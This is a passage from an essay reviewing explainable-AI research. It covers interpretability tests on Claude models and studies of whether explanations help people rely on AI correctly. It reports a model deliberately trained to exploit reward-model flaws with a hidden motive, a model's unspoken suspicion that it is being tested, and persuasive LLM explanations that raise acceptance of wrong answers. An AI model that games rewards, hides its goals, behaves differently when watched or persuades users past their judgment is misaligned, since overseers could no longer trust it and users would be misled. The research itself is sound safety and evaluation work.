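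### Testing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the next, the description gave "rabbit" as a likely rhyme.

The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and they added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", although this fully succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt one, a more precise test, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier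 research had located the planning.

Adding "mouse" to a description might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activation and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit named no number. This is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice, but the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

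Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of whether its method could help find a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included an invented research paper listing 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. An automated auditor had to work out why the model behaved oddly, without access to the training data. The paper reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

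This is a real improvement, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. It is also weaker evidence about the descriptions than it appears, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation and had therefore already learned about the invented paper. The clue might have come from the verbalizer's own parameters rather than from the activation. An auditor could use it either way, but the description would report what the activation contained only if the clue came from the activation.

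### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object to testing explanations by rebuilding activations from them. A description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without correctly stating what the activation does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to identify the state. If so, deleting the part about bad news would not change the test score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

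Suppressing the state could distinguish between these descriptions. If the state softens bad news, the model should become blunter, whereas if it estimates social class, how the model adapts to different readers should change.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some connection between the score and truth. When they deleted individual claims about the input text, losing a true claim generally hurt the rebuilding more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than losing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld infer that the score measures closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest. The experiment covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

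The objection is correct about what the score can establish, but the descriptions can still be useful, because what a model is about to do can help identify its state. "Planning to rhyme with rabbit" both identifies the state and describes what the model is about to do, and the rhyme experiment gave some independent support for it. The objection is strongest for claims about purpose or belief, where a wrong description could identify the state as well as a correct one.

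Anthropic largely accepts these limits. It acknowledges that descriptions can be wrong, that false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about the text, and that the verbalizer may infer things that are not in the activation. Its researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred across neighbouring words.

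This approach worked well when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. This is strong confirmation because the training data do not depend on any interpretability method. In another case, the model ignored a calculator's deliberately wrong answer of 492 and reported 491, which it seemed to have worked out beforehand. An attribution graph provided the confirmation in that case, but attribution graphs have their own weaknesses.

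Descriptions of the states that matter most to safety are the hardest to confirm. Anthropic used the descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled descriptions indicated it. This gave rates of 26% on problems from a well-known coding benchmark, 16% on tests for destructive actions, and less than 1% in real conversations. As a check, they found that the rate tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness and fell when they pushed them away from it.

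These checks show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference might be an artificial prompt or a familiar format rather than a belief about being tested. One description that counted as awareness read "Consistent with swebench task format". This supports their point, since a model could recognise a question's format without concluding that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. The method can also miss awareness. In a blackmail test, the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test.

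Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does, along with the share of checkable claims that were false. They would treat claims about function as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. The reconstructor makes such tests easier because researchers can edit one claim, convert the change into an activation and see how the model responds. But even a successful test may not settle how to describe the state. When researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", the model switched to odd numbers, but the edit could have changed a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to choose even numbers.

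## Whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still leave people no better at deciding when to follow the model's advice. DARPA's programme aimed to improve that decision. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing their decisions with and without explanations. Such experiments are a small part of the field, but they now cover decisions about house prices, exam questions and hospital patients.

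They measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- Liking: users find the explanation clear or helpful.
- Trust: users believe in the system and feel comfortable following it.
- Understanding: users know how the system behaves, for example well enough to predict its output.
- Calibrated reliance: users accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

Of these measures, only calibrated reliance means better decisions, and it can get worse while the others improve. In this invented example, an AI system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is correct on 60 of them.

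| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 60) | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 40) | 16 | 28 |
| All advice accepted | 64 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 48 + 24 = 72 | 54 + 12 = 66 |

Users trust the system more when it gives explanations, but they make six more mistakes. A study that included only correct advice would have missed this and reported an improvement from 48 to 54. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a real experiment with this limitation, and acknowledges that it considered only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct.

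The effect also depends on how accurate the AI is. With the same acceptance rates, explanations would improve decisions if the AI were right more than 75% of the time, because wrong advice would be rarer. Better decisions therefore don't prove that reliance is calibrated, since users of a good system can improve just by agreeing with it more often. To distinguish calibrated reliance from more frequent agreement, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records drone operators' decisions before and after they see the system's output. It separately measures how well they accept correct advice and how well they keep their own correct answers when the advice is wrong.

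### Placebo explanations and other controls

When people make better decisions after receiving AI advice with an explanation, the advice alone may be the reason. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that AI predictions made people's decisions more accurate and that adding explanations had no significant further effect. They point out that without a group that saw only the predictions, they could reasonably but wrongly have credited the explanations for the improvement.

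A placebo explanation, which looks like a reason but contains no information, is a stricter control. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people using a prototype meal recommender no explanation, a placebo or a real explanation. The placebo produced about as much trust as the real explanation, but with only about ten people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. In 2020, Dinu and colleagues used a placebo control in a larger experiment that measured decisions. Feature attributions helped only marginally and in some cases made decisions worse.

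Placebo explanations might work partly because people treat the presence of an explanation as "a general signal of competence", in the words of a study that Afroogh and colleagues quote. If so, even a perfectly faithful explanation could increase reliance for the wrong reason.

### A transparent model whose mistakes were harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some saw only the model's output, while others also saw the whole formula, so the explanation's faithfulness was not in doubt. The formula used either two features or eight, but every group saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

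In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. This transparency improved understanding but did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although the model's estimates were better than theirs. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula corrected these mistakes less than people who could not.

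The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. This supports their suspicion, but it also shows that the harm depended on the display and might not occur with a better one.

In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) recall an earlier experiment of theirs in which saliency maps made people worse at understanding an image classifier's mistakes.

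### Explanations in human-AI teams

If an AI is much more accurate than its users, they can improve by copying it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier reports of gains from explanations came from situations like this, where the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. For their own study, they chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other.

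More than 1,500 people took part, around 100 in each group. They judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by an expert. For the LSAT, they were expert arguments of at most two sentences.

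On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's answer. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the invented table.

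On book reviews, by contrast, people were 5% more accurate with explanations when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on their own and learned to rely on it less. People may therefore resist a persuasive explanation when they already know enough to reject the AI's answer.

### Clinicians and biased advice

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known medical test in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, each participant saw two cases without AI, six with AI and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

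Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see them with image-based explanations. Three of the six AI cases came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| AI predictions | Change without explanations, in percentage points (95% interval) | Change with explanations (95% interval) |
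|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Critics of explainable AI cite the 9.1-point fall, but the effect of the explanations is the difference between the two falls. That difference is estimated at 2.3 points after rounding, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations could have made accuracy slightly worse or prevented more than half of the loss. The experiment does not show that the explanations were useless, but they did not solve the problem, since accuracy remained well below the level without AI.

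This failure occurred even though the explanations exposed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who looked closely could have seen that the model was not relying on the lungs. Jabbour concluded that clinicians need explanations that are easier to understand.

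Other medical experiments found that the advice mattered more than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when saliency maps were added, but this last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as at low risk of bias.

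In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions strongly influenced them, but adding importance scores as explanations did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations had changed their prescriptions, so even with experts, a questionnaire would have been a poor way to measure the explanations' effect.

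### Explanations written by language models

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

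None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They note that this agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which people given explanations based on features or rules often made no better decisions than people given only the prediction.

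Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied answers that people could not easily check. They gave high-school graduates maths and science problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person saw eight problems, half of them with wrong answers, and earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. Each group had 25 people.

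| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they were as accurate overall as those who saw both sides (60.4%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation could be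 due to chance. The experiment gives a reason to test two-sided arguments further, but not yet to rely on them.

### Where explanations helped

Explanations have clearly improved decisions in some experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave domain experts AI predictions with or without heat maps. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with the maps was one-fifth of the rate without them. The experts were doing tasks from their own work, so they could compare what the AI highlighted with what they knew.

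The type of explanation also matters. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Valerie Chen and colleagues compared highlighted features with examples of similar past cases, on one task using tables and another using text. Only the examples improved overall performance.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found opposite results on two kinds of problem. The first was visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In a study of 27 people, participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed the same when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation. A second study, with 100 people, also found no significant benefit from explanations.

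In the LSAT study, by contrast, people did better when they saw explanations. Eighty people answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six. Those who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written explanation scored 72.5%. The second group accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), as calibrated reliance requires. They also scored higher than the AI's 60%, which they could not have done just by copying its answers.

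With 20 people in each group, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss. The gain may depend on how much the explanation contains. Cohen and colleagues also tried the short expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which raised the score only to 55.5%. The gain also fits Fok and Weld's view in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument. Even so, people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

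### Answers that the explanation does not contain

People can also make mistakes by reading more into an explanation than it contains. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes this in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The participants answered questions about explanations of an AI system's score for a credit card customer. No single explanation was enough to answer every question.

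The nine participants read the displayed information well but rarely noticed when it lacked the answer to a question. One explanation used curves to show how the score would change if one feature varied. All nine used the curves' shape to decide which features had mattered most to the current score, which the curves do not show. When given importance scores instead, four participants assumed that a feature with a negative importance score needed to increase. Bilodeau and colleagues had proved that importance scores alone cannot guarantee an answer to questions about how a feature should change.

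Showing several explanations together did not reliably help. Some people used a second explanation to confirm what they had wrongly inferred from the first, and others ignored it when it didn't fit that inference. Many mistakes also remained when a chatbot supplied the right explanation, because it never told people why their earlier inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then tested a chatbot that did tell them. In an online study, 316 people first looked at explanations, with or without the chatbot, and then answered ten questions without its help. Six of the questions had no answer in the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". After viewing the explanations without the chatbot, people recognised this 28.7% of the time for importance scores and 16.4% for curves. After viewing them with the chatbot, they recognised it 65.7% and 60.6% of the time.

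Part of the gain could come from learning that "cannot tell" is often the right response. Someone who chose it every time would have scored 60% overall, more than either group without the chatbot. But people who had used the chatbot also did better on the questions that did have answers, where a habit of choosing "cannot tell" would have lowered their scores. The study measured understanding, so it does not show whether chatbot users would make better decisions. The chatbot groups took about 16 minutes on average, compared with 10 for the others.

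### Remedies and what they cost

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two main ways to reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Designers can push users to consider the evidence for themselves, or they can show how certain the model is.

It is common to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In one of the apartment experiments, people estimated the price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the two earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that these people had already noticed the odd layouts. Because this compares separate experiments, it is weaker evidence than a direct test.

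Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Their designs, which they call cognitive forcing, made users decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. People relied on wrong advice less with these designs than with ordinary explanations. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least effective for the people who most need them. Bansal and colleagues also point out that AI saves little time if people have to solve every problem themselves first.

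Reducing overreliance also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose a warning makes the users in the invented example accept 8 pieces of wrong advice instead of 16, but also 36 pieces of right advice instead of 48. They would make 68 correct decisions instead of 72. Something similar seems to happen with language models. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites experiments in which marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced overreliance but didn't reliably improve calibrated reliance, and often took users more time. Giving users sources they could check worked better, because it reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

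Another option is to ask people for fewer decisions. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was much more probable than the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. They calculated this afterwards from the answers of 20 people, so it needs a proper trial. This rule would also leave nobody to catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes.

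### When approval becomes the target

Users' approval is easy to collect, and it can be a reasonable measure at first. On the LSAT questions, people gave ChatGPT-5's explanations the highest ratings for clarity and understanding, and those explanations also led to the best decisions. Goodhart's law becomes relevant when developers start selecting explanations for their ratings.

Users usually rate an explanation before they know whether the answer is right, so a convincing explanation can earn the same high rating even when the answer is wrong. If developers keep the higher-rated version each time, they select for whatever makes explanations convincing, including features unrelated to the answer's correctness. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this causal Goodhart if, for example, more fluent writing raised ratings without helping users find mistakes.

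In the exam experiment, choosing explanations by how helpful people found them would have favored the one-sided argument. People rated it helpful most often (83.0%), but they also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. The model's full reasoning would have ranked last, although the people who saw it judged answers as accurately as any other group. Palod and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection already happens, because developers train language models to give responses that people like.

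Persuasion may increase reliance only up to a point. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated language, and people did not follow them more than the neutral ones. Selecting explanations for user approval would probably favour subtler persuasion. None of these experiments trained a system on users' ratings and measured how their reliance changed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

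Users can also give lower ratings to designs that help them. Xuan and colleagues gave one group a chatbot that only pointed out what the explanation could not show. When the explanation consisted of importance scores, this group understood it better than people without a chatbot did, but rated it as less detailed. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the designs that reduced overreliance the most received the lowest ratings, so a company choosing a design by user satisfaction would have rejected them.

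## Whether an explanation can be both readable and faithful

Some critics argue that an explanation simple enough to read cannot be true of a complex model, so better methods and more careful tests could not fix the failures described so far. Rudin (2018) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and concluded that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong".

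### When a perfect explanation would be the model itself

Rudin argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore misrepresent the model for at least some inputs. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users who don't know which ones can't trust any of them.

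Users can find some of these errors by comparing both models' outputs on the same case, but this doesn't show whether the models computed those outputs in the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, included race as an input, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin would call such surrogates summaries or trends, since they show how outputs vary with features without showing how the model produced them.

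An average can also hide where a surrogate's errors occur. Afroogh and colleagues note that surrogates tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundary, where a small change in the input could change the decision. In an invented example, a bank's surrogate agrees with its loan model on 98% of clear cases, which make up 80% of applications, and on 58% of borderline ones. Its overall agreement is 90%, but it does little better than a coin toss for borderline applicants, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

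These are good reasons to distrust many surrogates, but they don't show that every explanation must be wrong. That would follow only if an explanation had to cover everything the model computes.

### Deep and simple explanations

Afroogh and colleagues (February 2026) call the conflict between faithfulness and readability the deep-superficial paradox. Deep explanations capture a model's workings but overwhelm readers. Superficial ones, such as a bar chart of important features, are easy to follow but leave out or misstate what the model did. They conclude that explainable AI cannot provide both truth and usefulness.

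This conclusion follows partly from their definitions. They define a deep explanation as scientifically sound but not inherently interpretable, which rules out a deep explanation that people can read. They would say that a model with such an explanation was already interpretable and didn't need explainable AI. Their definition of explainable AI also requires the surrogate's variables to differ meaningfully from the model's.

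Without these definitions, there is only a trade-off between readability and faithfulness, which varies with the model and the reader. An engineer can follow an account that would overwhelm a patient. The trade-off is severe for large language models, since nobody has produced an account of one that is both complete and short. This is strong evidence about present methods, but it doesn't show that such an account is logically impossible.

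### The proxy model paradox

Afroogh and colleagues also offer a more formal argument. Let M₁ be the black box and M₂ the surrogate, or proxy, that explains it. M₂ is complete if it represents every part of M₁'s mechanism in sufficient detail, and faithful if

internal process(M₂) ≈ internal process(M₁).

Let P be the set of proxies that fall short of this standard. The argument then runs as follows:

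1. Either M₂ is in P or it isn't.
2. If it isn't, M₂ explains M₁ fully. M₁ is now interpretable, so the proxy is superfluous and the method has eliminated itself.
3. If it is, the relationship between M₂ and M₁ remains opaque, and a third model, M₃, has to explain it.
4. If M₃ is complete and faithful, all the models become interpretable and the method again eliminates itself. If not, M₃ needs M₄, which needs M₅, and so on without end.

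In symbols,

(M₂ ∈ P → self-elimination ∨ infinite regress) ∧ (M₂ ∉ P → self-elimination).

The first step is harmless, but "sufficient detail" and "≈" are matters of degree. Someone therefore has to decide where P begins, and a proxy can meet the standard while being much shorter than the model.

The second step describes a successful explanation. Suppose a large neural network reads two sensors, and a researcher discovers that it only subtracts one reading from the other. The engineers could replace the network with the subtraction, but they would know this only because of the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues themselves allow that a model's transparency can be "immediate or achieved", and here the explanation achieved it.

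The third step is the weakest. An incomplete proxy doesn't need another model to explain it if people can measure its errors. The bank could run M₁ and M₂ on 1,000 new applications and count the disagreements. If they disagreed on 40, the error rate for similar applications would probably be between 3% and 5%. This test covers only outputs, so the bank would also need interventions to check whether the two models rely on the same features. Those tests have flaws of their own, as the disputes over proxy scores show, and someone can always ask for further evidence that a test is sound. But the same is true of any incomplete model of the weather or the economy, and forecasters can use one without an endless series of further models.

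Without the third step, the fourth has no regress to continue. Afroogh and colleagues compare their result to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would have to both contain itself and not contain itself. No such contradiction arises here, because each proxy explains a different model rather than itself. The argument is still a fair reason to be wary of surrogates whose errors nobody has measured.

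### Faithful answers to narrower questions

An explanation of one decision can be faithful without reproducing the whole model. Rudin points out that some interpretable models are large even though each explanation they provide is small. For example, a decision tree with 1,024 endpoints can reach any decision through ten yes-or-no questions. The ten answers for one applicant show exactly how the tree reached its decision, and the applicant doesn't need to see the other 1,023 endpoints.

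Neural networks don't offer such a convenient path, because a very large number of weights can contribute to each output. People can still ask narrow questions about them, such as "Would the model have approved this loan if the debts had been €1,000 lower?" Running the model once more gives a one-word answer that is readable and, for that question, perfectly faithful.

A faithful explanation may also be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a counterfactual explanation that is accurate about the model but would require someone to change their age or race. Rudin objects that the smallest change needed to get a different decision can differ from person to person, because it depends on circumstances not recorded in the database. One applicant could pay off €1,000 tomorrow, while another would find it easier to earn more.

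Some questions may have no short answer. When an output depends on a combination of hundreds of features, a brief explanation has to leave some of them out, and a list of importance scores cannot be guaranteed to show even whether raising one feature would raise the output. The claim that an explanation cannot be both readable and faithful is false for many specific questions, but it has been neither proved nor refuted for open questions about why a language model gave a particular answer.

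### The five alleged assumptions

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explainable AI depends on five false assumptions. The paper gives much less evidence that researchers hold these assumptions than that the assumptions are false.

| Alleged assumption | Evidence in the paper that researchers hold it |
|---|---|
| Explanations of a model's algorithm are necessary or beneficial for trust | Three cited works, and several more studies and guidelines cited elsewhere in the paper |
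| AI systems reason in much the same way as people | One cited work |
| Computing over data is a major part of how both people and AI form knowledge | Two cited works, one of them a general review of the field |
| AI can form reliable knowledge without continuing human feedback | None |
| Explanations lead users to the right level of trust | None beside the claim itself, but DARPA stated it as an aim |

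The paper doesn't quote the works it cites for the first three, or estimate how many researchers share their views.

The first assumption, which is common, combines the claims that explanations are necessary for trust and that they are beneficial to it. They are clearly not necessary, since people trust many systems they don't understand. But they are sometimes beneficial, and Afroogh and colleagues accept that they can foster trust in some cases. Afroogh and colleagues also note that studies of whether people adopt automated systems rarely distinguish black boxes from transparent ones, and infer that opacity may not be the main barrier. This evidence is weak, because studies that didn't measure the effect of opacity can't show that it is small.

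Afroogh and colleagues try to refute the second assumption by citing evidence that LIME, attention and some gradient-based maps can be misleading. This evidence shows that the methods can fail, but it doesn't show that their designers thought AI reasons like a person. LIME fits a line to the outputs of any model and would work the same way on a formula for the tides. A narrower version of the assumption is easier to find in the literature. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) criticise the belief that neural networks learn human concepts, such as wheels or wings, without being trained to. They argue that some training methods spread information across many units, and that disabling a unit that seems to represent wings hardly changes how a network classifies birds. Later experiments on language models make the evidence more mixed, since replacing a "Texas"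 feature with a "California" one changed the capital that Claude named.

The third and fourth assumptions are about where knowledge comes from. Afroogh and colleagues reply that people learn mostly by communicating, and that scientific communities test what their members claim. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher can use SHAP without any theory of how people learn. Users also don't generally leave AI to validate itself, since comparing explanations with expert knowledge was the most common check among the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed.

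The fifth assumption is the best documented and the most important. Experiments on reliance have often contradicted it, though explanations did help people on some tasks. Since the assumption is true only in some settings, researchers have a reason to find out how those settings differ from the rest.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with the critics that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. There are fewer short explanations than ways for a complex model to reach an output, so some different processes must share an explanation. Anyone who looks hard enough for a case where a method fails will find one, so Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep publishing such cases as proof that a method is unfaithful.

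An explanation can leave out information without stating anything false. Two applicants might both receive the explanation "income too low", which can be true of both even though the model gave income slightly more weight in one case.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness in two ways. Researchers could assess which models and tasks a method is faithful enough for, since it might work for film reviews and fail for question answering. They could also assess which inputs it is faithful enough for, down to a single decision. The bank with the 90% surrogate could then use the surrogate's explanations for clear cases and withhold them for borderline ones.

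Grading explanations by how faithful they are answers the demand for perfect faithfulness, but it requires a way to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition to later researchers, whose measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Someone also has to decide how much faithfulness is enough, and a bank might choose a lower standard than its customers would.

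### Idealisation and deception

Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. Physicists, for example, calculate with an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but the model helps them explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Philosophers call such deliberate simplifications idealisations.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses idealisation to defend post-hoc explanations against the charge that they are mere rationalisations. He argues that explainable AI should aim for understanding, and that a surrogate model can provide enough of it without matching every output or using a similar algorithm. A loan officer might learn from a linear surrogate that debt matters much more than age for one group of applicants, even if the true relationship is a curve.

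The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out how scientists use idealisations. Physicists know which assumptions of the ideal gas model are false and that the model becomes inaccurate at high pressure. Someone reading a saliency map usually does not know which parts are inaccurate or when to stop relying on it. Philosophers also disagree about what the false parts of an idealised model contribute. Some argue that only the true parts add to understanding, and that the false parts just make the model convenient.

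In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) also answers Rudin by observing that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, but the paper aims to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Sullivan describes idealisations as intentional distortions. LIME's straight line meets that condition, but an error from an unlucky random sample doesn't.

A deliberate simplification may still distort what someone wants to know, so intention can't be the whole test. ProPublica's linear model might be an acceptable simplification for estimating how COMPAS's scores differ between groups, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether COMPAS uses race, because the model itself used race by design.

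### A defence from healthcare

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to seven criticisms of explainable AI in medicine. They accept that simple explanations can hide a model's complexity and that complex ones are hard to use. But they treat this as an ordinary conflict between two goals, like the conflict between keeping patients alive and reducing costs, and see no reason to abandon either goal.

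Cinà and colleagues also reject the choice between explaining a medical AI system and testing it. They argue that testing should always happen, and that an explanation might make it cheaper by helping developers discard an implausible model before a clinical trial. Critics often point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine requires more understanding of some tools than others. For instance, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because operators need to know how the machines can fail. They add that AI can become unreliable when its input data change, and can spread through hospitals very quickly.

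These are good reasons to want explanations, but they don't show that current explanations are accurate enough. Discarding a model because its explanation looks implausible could mean losing a good one. For example, an accurate model may use age only to correct a blood pressure reading. Cinà and colleagues also compare misused explanations with p-values, which researchers often misinterpret but still use. But a statistician can tell when someone has misread a p-value because it has an agreed definition, which many explanations lack.

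Their case is stronger for some data than for others. A highlighted patch of a scan may contain a kidney, but a doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the patch. If an explanation highlights body mass index and glucose in a patient's record, the doctor at least knows what those features mean. Cinà and colleagues don't think the field is ready for rules that require particular methods, so they suggest letting developers choose a method and requiring them to justify the choice.

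### What the proposed reforms would change

Critics and defenders have proposed several reforms. Each deals with at least one of the doubtful premises but depends on another that needs testing.

| Reform | Premise it repairs or avoids | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
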